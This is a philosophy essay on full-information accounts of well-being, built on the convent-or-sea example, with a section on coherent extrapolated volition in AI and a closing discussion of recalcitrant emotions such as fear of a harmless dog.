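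John Stuart Mill used experience to rank pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). On his view, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. A pig might think a pig's life better than a human being's, but Mill replies that the pig knows only its own side of the question. (His human judges have never been pigs, so they presumably know the other side only through pleasures that people and pigs share.)

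Mill also had to explain why some people who have enjoyed both poetry and drink end up choosing drink. He answered that they had already lost the capacity to enjoy the higher pleasure, through neglect or lack of opportunity, and so could no longer judge. This answer is rather convenient for him, but experience can indeed change the person making the comparison, so someone could try two things without ever being able to compare them.

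"Epiphenomenal Qualia" (Frank Jackson, 1982) gives the best-known reason for doubting that a good enough description could replace experience. Jackson imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

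Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical, though he later changed his mind. The difficulty for full-information tests doesn't depend on that conclusion. Lewis held that seeing red gives Mary the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it, but no information. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) takes no side and allows that what people learn from experience may be physical information in a special form. On all these views, Mary couldn't properly imagine red until she had seen it. Lewis's theory of value requires the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing, so it seems to require a good deal of experience too.

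### Sobel's argument

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that these accounts are unworkable, because nobody could get the experience they require and then use it to rank the lives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a full-information account, how good a life would be for a person depends on how she would rank it, if fully informed, against the other lives open to her.
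2. She isn't fully informed about a life unless she knows what it would be like to live it.
3. For some lives, no description conveys this, so she would have to live them.
4. If she lives them in series and remembers the earlier ones, her memories colour the later ones. She then doesn't find out what the later ones would be like for someone without those memories.
5. If she forgets each life before she starts the next, she judges each from a different standpoint, and her judgements need not agree.
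6. If all her memories return at the end, she has a single standpoint again. But it may be so unlike the standpoints from which she lived the lives that she can't evaluate them adequately.
7. So nothing ensures that there is a ranking of the kind that the account needs.

Suppose that Ines, who is twenty-two and has never left her quiet home town, could either enter an enclosed convent or join the crew of her uncle's boat. In the convent, she would pray seven times a day and spend fifty years with the same eighteen women. On the boat, she would become an adventurer, face storms, debts and frostbite, and make friends in forty ports.

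Ines can learn from the convent's timetable and a former nun's memoirs that the bell rings at half past five, but probably not what it is like to pray in the dark in her thirtieth year there and feel sure that somebody is listening. Premise 3 is quite plausible in her case. It would be less plausible if she were choosing between two office jobs in the same town, because she could form a fair idea of each from her past experience.

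So her informed self has to live both lives. If she goes to sea first, she enters the convent remembering gales and foreign harbours. The silence might then feel restful or suffocating, but either way it would not feel as it would to Ines, who would come to it from a quiet town. If she enters the convent first, she goes to sea after fifty years of obedience, and might find even a bad voyage thrilling or indecent. Campbell's smaller example is the news of President Kennedy's assassination, which would have its real effect only the first time if every life on the list included 1963. The two orders could therefore produce two rankings, and the account gives no reason to trust one over the other.

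The amnesia version removes this problem, because the nun has never been to sea and the adventurer has never taken vows. But each may now die convinced that no life could have been better than hers, since she knows what her own life was like and knows nothing of the other's.

Sobel finds a similar conflict within a single life, because a person's outlook changes as she gets older. In Campbell's illustration, we could idealise Susan as she was at five or twenty, or as she is now, at fifty, and the three informed Susans might want different things for her. In a post on the forum LessWrong about Sobel's objections, crazy88 and a co-author point out that choosing one moment looks ad hoc, while combining them all requires a way to weigh one Susan's preferences against another's.

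Now suppose the adviser's memories return. She remembers kneeling before dawn, certain that God was there, and she remembers sitting in a bar in Ushuaia, making fun of nuns. If she wakes up as a sceptic, she will see the prayers as fifty years of talking to nobody, and if she wakes up devout, she will see the voyages as running away. Either way, she remembers the other outlook but no longer has it, which is not much like living with it.

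Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author note that perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go insane. The argument is better off without this claim, because nobody knows whether it is true and the disagreement between the nun and the adventurer doesn't depend on anyone's mental health.

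### A different person with a larger mind

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) opens with choices like Ines's, such as the choice between a secular and a religious life. Rosati asks how we could compare the loves and hates we would have as "the different persons we would become". Norlin (1995) distinguishes two arguments in his review of her article.

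The first is about authority. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Norlin illustrates this with someone who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her informed self has to empathise with them to know how much this hurts them, but she may be unable to do so herself. She may not care that this more sensitive adviser wants her to stop. Likewise, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

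Suppose Ines isn't religious, and her informed self comes back from the convent devout and recommends it. Shemmer considers a conversion of this kind, which the available information permits but doesn't require. Ines could fairly say, in words he quotes from Rosati, that the adviser is "not really her". Rosati is unsure how much this proves. She grants that the adviser needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a better-informed view. But she worries that the changes needed to inform someone so fully could also give the adviser traits that the actual person would find repugnant.

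If the adviser's faith came from discovering something in the chapel, Ines has reason to listen, even if she can't yet understand what it was. She has much less reason if fifty years of singing psalms would have made almost anyone devout, whether or not there was anything to discover. An outside observer might be unable to tell which is the case, and perhaps the adviser couldn't either.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the adviser against Rosati's related charge that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are among a person's motives. If Ines wishes she were less self-absorbed, she already has a reason to listen to a less self-absorbed version of herself. This is a good answer where the adviser has changed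 in a way Ines hopes to change, but it doesn't help with a faith she doesn't want.

Rosati's second argument is that the idea of the adviser is incoherent. Living a life can change a person's tastes, whereas trying liquorice ice cream does not. In Norlin's example, someone chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

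Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. That seems right, since a novelist can write a convincing saint and a convincing crook and still know which she would rather be. But she has that preference because she has kept her own character throughout. If Ines's adviser keeps Ines's character, the adviser may be able to prefer one life, but it is doubtful that she has appreciated the convent as a nun would.

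Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, starts with cases that favour these theories. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. One fact is enough to change that desire, but Loeb objects that knowledge of every possible life may exceed what any human mind could hold. If Ines has sixty years ahead of her and only a thousand lives worth comparing, her fully informed adviser has to remember sixty thousand years of life.

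Giving the adviser a larger mind raises two problems. Velleman, whom Campbell quotes, points out that there are many ways to alter a person so that she knows everything, and that they may leave her with different desires. It is also unclear why an adviser with such a mind should speak for Ines. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says that the limitations removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Taking vows is a serious matter for Ines partly because she has only one life to give to them, whereas an adviser on her six-hundredth life would be giving them only a small part of her experience.

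### Experiences that change the preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem for the actual person making the choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. Mary's first sight of red is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Having a child can be both.

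In one of Paul's examples, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that she can't understand until she tries it. But they say this as vampires, and she would love drinking blood after the change, though the thought of it disgusts her now.

The usual advice for making a decision is to work out how likely each outcome is and how much one would value it. If an outcome is a wholly new kind of experience, the person doesn't know what it would be like, so she can't assign it a value on that basis. If the experience would also change her preferences, she has two sets of values, one from before and one from after.

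A full-information account deals with the first problem by stipulating that the adviser has already been a nun, but the second remains. Suppose Ines would now rate the convent three out of ten and the sea eight, but after ten years as a nun would rate the convent nine and the sea two. More information about either life doesn't determine which pair of ratings to use. One reason to favour her present preferences is that she is the one asking for advice, but by that standard a boy whose family has taught him to despise books would have little to gain from learning to love them. Favouring her later preferences is no better, because either life might leave her glad she chose it.

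Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice can decide based on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. This may help Ines decide, but it doesn't identify which life would be better for her, which a full-information account has to do.

### How much accuracy the comparison needs

Campbell thinks Sobel and Rosati ask too much. Nobody can fully appreciate the tastes of chocolate and strawberry at once, yet people compare them all the time. He concedes that an adviser can't simultaneously share a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But she could revisit each life as often as she liked, with perfect recall afterwards, which would make her comparison far more reliable than any that people make now.

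He even proposes a way to score the lives. The adviser compares them in pairs, giving a life two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. A tie means only that she can't tell which life is better, so she may be unable to separate X from Y, or Y from Z, and still be sure that X beats Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, which gives a rough but usable ranking.

However, Campbell is trying to measure only how well a life goes from the inside, not well-being as a whole, and his adviser reports only which life *felt* better. He remarks that a laboratory rat might manage such a task by pressing levers. He expects all competent advisers to agree, because he thinks each life already contains a certain amount of satisfaction and the adviser only has to notice it. He doesn't claim that they would agree about what to *want*. The most satisfying life available to someone might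 be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most people's informed selves wouldn't want it for them.

In Ines's case, Campbell's method could establish that the nun felt better, on the whole, than the adventurer. The two advisers could accept that and still disagree, because the adventurer may think contentment isn't worth fifty years indoors. Campbell has shown that one sort of comparison survives Sobel's argument, but Railton and Rawls needed a different sort.

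One could also accept that the informed selves disagree and conclude that some lives are incomparable. Perhaps neither the convent nor the sea is better for Ines, and they aren't exactly equal either, since making the convent slightly warmer wouldn't make it the better life. A theory of well-being may not have to rank every pair of lives, just as a theory of baldness doesn't have to classify every head.

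Campbell rejects incomparability, at least for satisfaction. If somebody can't say whether a Thai meal was better than an hour of playing catch with his son, we can imagine adding a hair in the dish, a rude waiter and too much spice until he is sure that playing catch was better. Campbell infers that the original experiences were merely too close in value for him to tell which was better. But someone who believes in incomparability can agree that playing catch was better than a bad enough meal. The example leaves open whether the original pair differed by a small amount or by no definite amount.

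It is reasonable to conclude that Ines's two possible lives are incomparable, and many other comparisons can still be made. Both lives would presumably be better for her than fifty years of untreated depression, and every version of her would say so. But people may get no recommendation from the account in the large decisions where they most want advice.

Norlin proposes that the account require a person to know everything she is *capable* of knowing about her options, rather than everything there is to know about them. He thinks Rosati might accept this, because she refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person isn't in emotional distress and is aware of the available information. Ines would then need no amnesia or extra lifetimes, and her informed self would clearly be her.

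Convents already do something similar. A woman normally spends several years as a postulant, as a novice and under temporary vows before she commits for life. But the order also uses those years to form her character, so by the time she knows what the life is like, she may no longer judge it as she would have on the day she arrived. If she never enters, then on the modest account her good depends on preferences she formed partly in ignorance of what the life is like. Theorists originally moved from actual to informed desires because this kind of ignorance can lead people to want what is bad for them.

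The most ambitious reply rejects premise 2, the requirement that the adviser know what each life would be like to live. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa argues that someone can assess a life from propositional knowledge (knowing *that* various things are true of it), without taking up the standpoint of the person who lives it. He finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Mary, for example, learns what red looks like when she leaves her room, but this doesn't settle whether seeing red is worth the trouble. And Ines can rank decades in a dungeon below both the convent and the boat without having been imprisoned.

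In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends idealisation and mentions someone who would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. A reliable friend could tell him this, and that might be all he needs to know to choose it sensibly. He still wouldn't know what pineapple tastes like, but the taste matters to his decision mainly because he would enjoy it.

If this is right, the adviser doesn't have to live the lives, and the difficulties about series and amnesia both disappear. She keeps Ines's standpoint throughout and learns, as one fact among others, that the nun would be glad to be a nun. This seems the best of the replies, but it works better for pineapple than for the convent. The man who hasn't tried pineapple already wants to eat things he enjoys, but Ines would have to decide how much it matters to her that she would come to love a life she now finds bleak, which is Paul's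 problem again. There may also be satisfactions so unfamiliar that even an accurate report would move her much less than it should.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In a forum post, crazy88 and a co-author ask whether Sobel's argument also threatens a proposal in artificial intelligence. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested guiding a highly capable AI by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would converge. To work this out, a system might first have to work out what each individual would want, which would make the proposal closely resemble an ideal-adviser theory.

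The post's main answer is that philosophers' accounts and an AI's method have different purposes. Philosophers such as Railton were trying to define a person's good, so their accounts have to give plausible answers in every case. An AI needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for people, so it could tolerate errors that would refute a definition.

The post illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The system would simulate many versions of Ines, starting from different ages and following different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. The nun and the adventurer would both have seats. Nobody would have to live more than one life, so amnesia wouldn't be necessary, and the vote would combine the conflicting voices. But no member would have the experience to compare her life with all the others. If most of the possible paths led to madness, a randomly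 selected parliament could also be made up of mad members. And sufficiently detailed simulations might be people, to whom somebody would have duties.

Several commenters object that Sobel's adviser has human weaknesses that an AI needn't share. A person might go mad after a thousand lives or forget what the first was like, but an AI that models those lives needn't do either. One commenter also questions the assumption that whoever has lived a life is best placed to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason for anyone to give him some. He would rather have addiction judged by his present values, using an accurate account of what it would do to him.

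This resolves the worries about memory and sanity, which depend on human psychology, but not the disagreement between the nun and the adventurer. If the system judges by Ines's present values, it treats the nun's faith much like the addict's enthusiasm, and the nun might object that she had learned something while the addict had only acquired a craving. The commenter admits that his proposal moves this difficulty into the task of working out a person's values. The parliament doesn't remove it either. Another commenter asks why voting should settle conflicts between versions of one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between different people.

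## Why surviving full information should give a desire authority

Suppose somebody solved all these problems, and Ines had an informed self who was sane, remembered everything and definitely preferred the convent. Ines herself wants to go to sea. She could reasonably ask why this other woman's preference should decide what is good for her.

Anyone who thinks that desires merely indicate what is good can easily explain why informed desires have authority. An informed person knows more, so she is more likely to have noticed which life is better. Subjectivists can't give this explanation, since they hold that a life is better for Ines *because* she has the right sort of desire for it. If wanting something can make it good, it isn't obvious why an uninformed desire shouldn't do so as well as an informed one.

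### Enoch's watch

David Enoch pressed this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He uses "idealise" to mean replacing a person's actual responses with the ones she would have in better conditions, such as full information. Sobel sets out the argument in some detail in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a reply to Enoch.

If a woman wants to know the time, it makes sense for her to charge her watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the watch is supposed to match a time that doesn't depend on it. Enoch then imagines that the time did depend on her watch, so that its showing ten past three *made* it ten past three. A flat battery couldn't mislead her then, since, in his words, "that this is the reading would make it right". Likewise, it makes sense to inform a desire if it tracks a good that is independent of it, but if the desire creates the good, there seems to be nothing for the information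 to improve.

Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, but doing so leads to hopeless conclusions about what benefits people. Counting informed desires leads to better conclusions, but he thinks the only good reasons for counting them assume that some things were good before anyone wanted them.

Perhaps the better verdicts are reason enough to give informed desires authority. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that these verdicts are right, but he points out that many theories could in principle deliver the same ones. Even a theory that just listed everything that benefits each person could do so. Sobel doubts that subjectivists were ever just trying to get the answers they wanted, because a common complaint about informed selves is that nobody can know much about what those selves would want. That is a fair point about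 motives, though theorists do adjust the idealisation when it gives the wrong verdict in a case. Railton, for example, turned the informed self into an adviser so that his account wouldn't imply that learning does people no good.

Lewis suggested a different reason. When people wonder whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the resulting desires more than the ones they started with. A theory that gives authority to informed desires seems to fit this practice. Enoch accepts that people do this, but he thinks most of them assume, perhaps without noticing, that some things are worth having regardless of what anyone wants, and use their imaginations to find out which. The assumption may be false, but it would still best explain the habit.

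A subjectivist could agree with all of this, say that most people are confused, and propose a new understanding of value that keeps the habit of consulting informed desires but drops the belief in independent value. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't threaten a theory that is openly revisionary in this way, though he doesn't say that such a theory is free of other problems. This is a large concession because, as Sobel says, subjectivists who idealise have typically offered their accounts as revisions. Brandt, for example, said outright that he wanted to replace the word "good". But a subjectivist who proposes this revision still has to explain why we should keep consulting informed desires, so she needs to know what information does for a desire.

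### Sobel's ice creams

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the most obvious answer, which is that information shows people what they are choosing. Suppose a dairy wants to find out which of six ice cream flavours a man likes best. The testers ask him to rinse his mouth between spoonfuls and make sure he is about equally hungry each time. They also vary the order, so that the toothpaste he used that morning doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do all this without knowing which flavour will win. Like the woman with the watch, they are trying to get something right, in their case how each ice cream tastes to him. His preference among those tastes then determines which is his favourite.

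In the same way, Sobel argues, there is already a fact about what ten years at sea would be like for Ines, and the point of idealising is to give her an accurate idea of it. This doesn't require a prior fact about whether the ten years would be *good* for her. Unlike a watch, a desire has an object, and a person can be wrong about the object without being wrong about its value.

He adds that a desire that depends on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not for the thing as it is. He doesn't deny that the person wants it. But people say, once they know better, that they never "really" wanted something, and he thinks they mean this mismatch. If he is right, an informed desire has some merit *as a desire*, whether or not it gives the verdicts that philosophers expect.

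Enoch also argues that subjectivists are committed to actual desires from the start. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to be something that could engage her, and Enoch takes this to mean her as she is, not an improved version of her. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more, but do feel alienated from some of their actual desires. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse to ask for fear that the answer would give them a desire that wasn't their own. Sobel's answer seems right, and it removes most of the presumption in favour of actual desires. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

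Part of the dispute is over what a subjectivist can appeal to and still be a subjectivist. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) distinguish subjectivism by the role it gives "warrantless attitudes" in grounding well-being. These are presumably attitudes, such as a liking for butter pecan ice cream, that don't need to be warranted by any value their objects already have. Sobel's reason for idealising seems compatible with subjectivism by this standard, because an accurate impression of butter pecan doesn't give anyone a warrant for liking it. But an uninformed liking can be just as warrantless, so a subjectivist can't use this standard to decide which likings count.

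Sobel's reason for idealising also supports much less information than Brandt prescribed. Ruth learned nothing about what treating animals is like from the four-hundred-page history of veterinary licensing, so it should not affect the verdict. Gibbard's diner, put off his soup by thoughts of digestion, has learned something true about dinner. But his nausea, like the toothpaste, interferes with judging the taste, and a careful tester would wait for it to wear off. Sobel's reason also depends on people being able to forecast their options accurately, which his own earlier argument about living many lives put in doubt. He accepts that his reason doesn't support an idealisation that can't guarantee such a forecast.

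### Goals that are not matters of taste

Ice cream is an easy case for a subjectivist. Sobel (1997) points out in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* that even a philosopher who believes some things are good or bad for people regardless of their attitudes can let a man's preferences settle which flavour is better for him. The same philosopher may hold that a seriously unequal relationship is bad for someone however she feels about it. A wife might defer to her husband on everything, know exactly what that is like, and want it to continue. Her desire is for the marriage as it really is, so it has all the authority that accuracy can give it, but this philosopher will still think the marriage is bad for her.

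Sobel replied in 2009 that this is a dispute about subjectivism as a whole. Enoch had claimed that idealising makes no sense even on subjectivist terms, and the ice cream example need only show that it does make sense on those terms. That is a good reply to Enoch, but it means the example does not support a subjectivist view of marriage. Sobel later worked on a mixed theory, and Wall and Sobel (2020), in *A robust hybrid theory of well-being*, assume without argument that well-being has a significant objective component.

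An accurate forecast also helps less when a person wants something he will never experience, as Edgar wants posthumous fame. Edgar could still picture that fame wrongly, imagining scholars arguing over his metre when his actual readers will be schoolchildren made to memorise his lines. If he stopped wanting fame when he learned this, Sobel could fairly say that he had wanted a different sort of fame. But the man who counts blades of grass has no such false picture, because he has been counting for years and knows precisely what it is like.

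An anonymous referee gave Sobel another reason for doubt. The man at the dairy presumably came in wanting to eat something he would enjoy, and he learned from the test which flavour that was. So he may have learned only the means to an end he already had.

### Counting the desires people actually have

Some desire theorists go further and give up idealisation altogether. They return to the simple desire-fulfilment theory, which bases a person's good on what they actually want. Murphy (1999) argues for a theory of this kind in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Such a theory needs no informed self, so nobody has to live both in a convent and on a boat to find out what is good for Ines.

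The simple theory still has to explain why ignorant people so often get what they want and suffer for it. The main explanation is that they wanted it as a means. Williams's man with the bottle of petrol wants a gin and tonic, and nothing is wrong with that desire. Sobel reports Hubin's view that disappointment on getting something can be a sign that the person never wanted it intrinsically. Enoch would ask why intrinsic desires should count and others not. A fairly natural answer is that a person who wants something only as a means doesn't care about it in itself, so if it doesn't work, getting it gives her nothing she cared about.

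When the desire is intrinsic, the simple theorist says that satisfying it does some good but leads to a greater loss. Heathwood argues that ill-informed desires either aren't defective or are defective in a way that the theory can allow. In his example, the man with the cherry allergy gets some good from eating the pie but loses much more when he is ill and can't go hiking. *Desire Fulfillment* (2004), a blog post, argues more generally that if people are worse off for getting what they wanted, this is presumably because it frustrated their other preferences.

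Murphy also sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Ruth's interest in animals started with a mistake about her grandfather, but that doesn't make a day at the practice any less good for her.

The line between means and ends may not be in quite the right place, though. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes a father who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card. He may want them only for what they lead to, yet getting them seems good for him. Heathwood now prefers to ask whether a person is genuinely attracted to something or merely disposed to go after it. He imagines a smoker who dies of an unrelated aneurysm after a miserable month without cigarettes. An idealiser can say that the man wouldn't have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood instead discounts the desire because abstaining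 never appealed to the man, so this version too doesn't need to ask what an informed person would want.

### Marrying the wrong man

Sobel opens his article with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. We can call them Hattie and Ned. Hattie imagines long suppers and a house full of visitors, but Ned eats standing up and can't bear company. She hasn't noticed this because they have only met at other people's parties on weekends.

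Sobel's test is whether Hattie would want to marry Ned if she had an accurate impression of life with him. If she wouldn't, her actual desire is for a marriage to Ned as she imagines him, and the wedding doesn't benefit her by satisfying that desire. It makes no difference whether she wanted the marriage for its own sake.

A simple theorist's verdict depends on whether Hattie wants to marry Ned as a means or for its own sake. If she wants to marry him because she thinks he will provide companionship, she has chosen the wrong means, like the man with the petrol, and her desire for companionship needs no correction. But suppose she wants to be married to Ned for its own sake, including the silent suppers. On the simple theory, the wedding then gives her something good, but the marriage is bad for her overall because it frustrates so much else that she wants.

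The claim that a doomed marriage is good for her in some respect sounds less absurd if, four years in, she is lonely and bored but still glad every morning that she married Ned. If she stops wanting to be his wife in the first week, the simple theorist can say that any good the marriage did her ended that week.

The two views differ most over things that people want for their own sake and find hollow when they get them. A man trains for three years to climb a particular mountain, with no further aim that he can name, and feels nothing at the top. Hubin suggests that he may never have wanted the climb for its own sake and was perhaps after a sense of triumph. That is sometimes true, but a theorist who says it of every disappointed climber invents a deeper desire whenever the obvious one disappoints. Sobel can say more simply that the man wanted the summit as he pictured it. A simple theorist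 who won't invent the deeper desire has to say that reaching the summit did the man some good. Mariqueo-Russell denies that such disappointments, which he calls "Dead Sea apples", give anyone a reason to prefer idealised desires to actual ones.

If the simple theorists are right, knowing all the facts about Ned would correct Hattie's choice of husband but leave her desire for companionship as it was. Facts might also extinguish an intrinsic desire, but that would change what is good for the person rather than reveal a mistake. A diner who can no longer face tripe after learning where it comes from has lost a dinner that would have been good for him. If some fact made the grass-counter stop wanting to count, it wouldn't follow that counting had been bad for him. Nor would his goal be any better if it survived every fact.

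## Emotions that persist against known facts

A fear's persistence against known facts doesn't usually count in its favour. Thomason, in *How Should We Feel about Recalcitrant Emotions?*, retells Patricia Greenspan's example of a man who is attacked by a rabid dog and then fears every dog, including Fido, whom he knows well. He says that Fido is harmless, but he backs away when Fido comes near. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, call an emotion recalcitrant if a person has it despite making a judgement in tension with it. Hume's man in the iron cage, who trembles although he knows that the bars will hold, is another example.

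### What the emotion conflicts with, and for how long

Owen believes that Fido has never bitten anyone and judges that Fido isn't dangerous. The first belief is plainly factual. The second is less clearly so because, as D'Arms and Jacobson point out, "dangerous" can refer to risk, which an actuary could measure, or to whether something is worth fearing, which is an evaluative question. Their example is a hobby that often becomes a habit. A beginner could learn from statistics how likely she is to get hooked, but not whether being hooked is something to fear.

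An emotion can conflict with a factual belief alone. Mitchell, in *Affective Persistence and the Normative Phenomenology of Emotion*, takes from Ronald de Sousa the case of someone who doesn't believe in ghosts but still fears them, for instance when she is alone at night in a spooky house. She needn't think ghosts are harmless, and may think they would be dreadful if they existed.

A person can also know all the relevant facts and be afraid without any conflict between the fear and their judgement. According to figures Thomason quotes, a visitor to Yellowstone has about a one in 2.7 million chance of being injured by a grizzly bear. One hiker concludes that the bears there aren't worth fearing, but is afraid of them anyway. Another knows the same figure, but thinks a mauling would be so horrible that even this risk calls for fear. Only the first hiker's fear is recalcitrant. A typical full-information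 test would give both hikers the figure and leave the evaluative judgement to them.

A conflict between emotion and judgement can also end in seconds. In an example from Grzankowski's *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, someone turns a corner, sees a large, brightly coloured snake and takes fright, then recognises the pattern of a harmless species that mimics venomous ones. For a moment he still fears what he judges harmless, but then he calms down and walks on. Mitchell uses "affective persistence" for cases in which deflating thoughts have no substantial effect while the emotion lasts. For example, a nervous passenger tells herself that turbulence is only a change in air pressure, but the thought has little effect on her fear.

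Owen's fear also persists in another sense, since it goes away when Fido leaves the room and returns when Fido does. Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, observes that people can't revise a bout of jealousy on the spot but can become less prone to jealousy over time. So an emotion that doesn't respond to the facts at first might still do so months later. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which involves many repetitions, concerns this longer period.

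### Contradictory beliefs

The simplest theory of fear is that to fear something is, at least in part, to judge it dangerous. This explains how fear can be about something and how it can be mistaken. If true, it would also support full-information tests, because the facts should remove a fear as easily as they remove any other false judgement.

On this theory, though, Owen judges both that Fido is dangerous and that he isn't. People sometimes contradict themselves, and Majeed allows that an unconscious judgement might lie behind some recalcitrant fears. But he finds it implausible that every such fear involves a flat contradiction, given how common these fears are. D'Arms and Jacobson add that a phobic person seems less like someone who believes in the danger once we look beyond what he avoids. Owen, for example, keeps away from Fido but doesn't warn his visitors.

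Defenders of the judgement theory can point out that beliefs are sometimes stubborn too. *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs* (Pendoley 2023) cites experiments in which people keep relying on information after learning it is false, and argues that such beliefs behave much like recalcitrant emotions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks beliefs always yield to evidence, but it is less convincing for ordinary fears. Grzankowski accepts that people cling to beliefs bound up with their identities, but doubts that many people's identities depend on whether a glass bridge over a canyon is safe.

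### The stick in the water

A straight stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight, and nobody accuses them of contradicting themselves. Several philosophers, including Sabine Döring, have therefore compared emotions to perceptions. Fido likewise looks dangerous to Owen, who judges that he isn't. In a sentence Pendoley quotes, Döring writes that the content of such an emotion "merely appears to be true" to the person who has it.

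The comparison explains why the fear persists and avoids the contradiction, but it seems to excuse Owen completely. We think Owen should either stop being afraid of Fido or change his mind about him, whereas we don't expect anyone to stop seeing the bend in the stick. Grzankowski raises this objection even for the snake, where the fear lasts only a moment, because he thinks that the person was right to calm down and that the perceptual theory can't explain why. An optician may find that a patient's eyes work badly without judging his blurred view of the chart inappropriate.

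Döring (2015), in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?*, accepts that the emotion violates no requirement of rationality. On her view, a person becomes incoherent only if she lets it influence her reasoning or her actions. Suppose someone believes she ought to go hiking in the Alps, but a fear of heights that she considers baseless stops her from even intending to go. She is then irrational because she doesn't intend to do what she believes she ought to do. Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, develops the part of this view that concerns reasoning.

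This seems right about the man in the cage, who can tremble and still reason well. It is harder to apply to Owen, because his fear affects what he notices and what he is ready to do before he can restrain it.

### Leaning towards a rejected view

In *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions*, Brady (2009) focuses on how emotions direct attention and prepare the body to act. He holds that an emotion thereby inclines a person to accept an evaluative construal, which is a way of seeing something as, for instance, threatening. Fear keeps Owen's attention on Fido's teeth and prepares his legs to run, and so inclines him to accept that Fido is a threat. But Owen has already considered and rejected that view. Brady thinks that this inclination makes the fear irrational without making it a contradiction.

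He also regards the fear as a waste of effort. A woman who believes her house won't burn down may still sensibly insure it, because she wants financial security. But Owen is vigilant for the sake of safety, and he thinks he is already safe.

Grzankowski objects that illusions incline people to believe things too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two lines of the same length look unequal, and we are primed to believe that they are unequal, yet this isn't irrational. Brady's answer is that illusions don't hold our attention against our will as fears do, which is plausible. But Grzankowski also complains that wasting effort is merely impractical, while Owen seems inconsistent, and here Grzankowski has the stronger argument. If Owen had unlimited attention and energy, his fear wouldn't use up anything he needed, but it would fit no better with what he thinks of Fido. Brady could still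 argue that the inclination itself is irrational, but it isn't obvious that someone is at fault for an inclination that she resists.

### Inferior reasons

In *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, Benbaji (2013) argues that comparing recalcitrant emotions to perception is misleading and that they are more like weakness of will. Someone who stays up to watch a film when she thinks she should be asleep has a reason to watch it, but a weaker one than her reason to go to bed. A recalcitrant emotion likewise responds to reasons, but to weaker ones.

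This fits Owen's case fairly well. Thomason complains that philosophers tend to omit the rabid dog's attack when they discuss the example. The attack could have killed Owen, and she sees nothing irrational in fearing the type of animal that once nearly killed him. Benbaji can agree that the attack gives Owen some reason to fear Fido, but add that his long acquaintance with Fido gives him a better reason not to.

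The account has more trouble with fears that don't seem to respond to a reason at all. Majeed describes research by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux on two routes by which the brain can produce an emotion. The slower route passes through the cortex, while the faster one runs directly from the thalamus to the amygdala and can set off a response before the person has consciously seen what is in front of her. Even if a coiled hose's shape counts as a poor reason for fear, a person who jumps at it this way wasn't yet aware of the shape, so she can hardly have given in to a reason she knew to be inferior. Weak-willed people can also usually do otherwise. The woman could have turned off the film, whereas Owen can't simply decide to stop being afraid.

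### Being wrong whatever the dog is like

Grzankowski explains the inconsistency by the standards that apply to the emotion and the judgement. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and a judgement is correct if it is true. Owen's fear is unfitting if Fido is harmless, and his judgement is false if Fido is dangerous, so he is bound to violate one standard or the other. Grzankowski thinks the pair is inconsistent because this violation is guaranteed. The account doesn't require fear to be a judgement, or even to have a content that could be true or false. He thinks something similar happens with desires.

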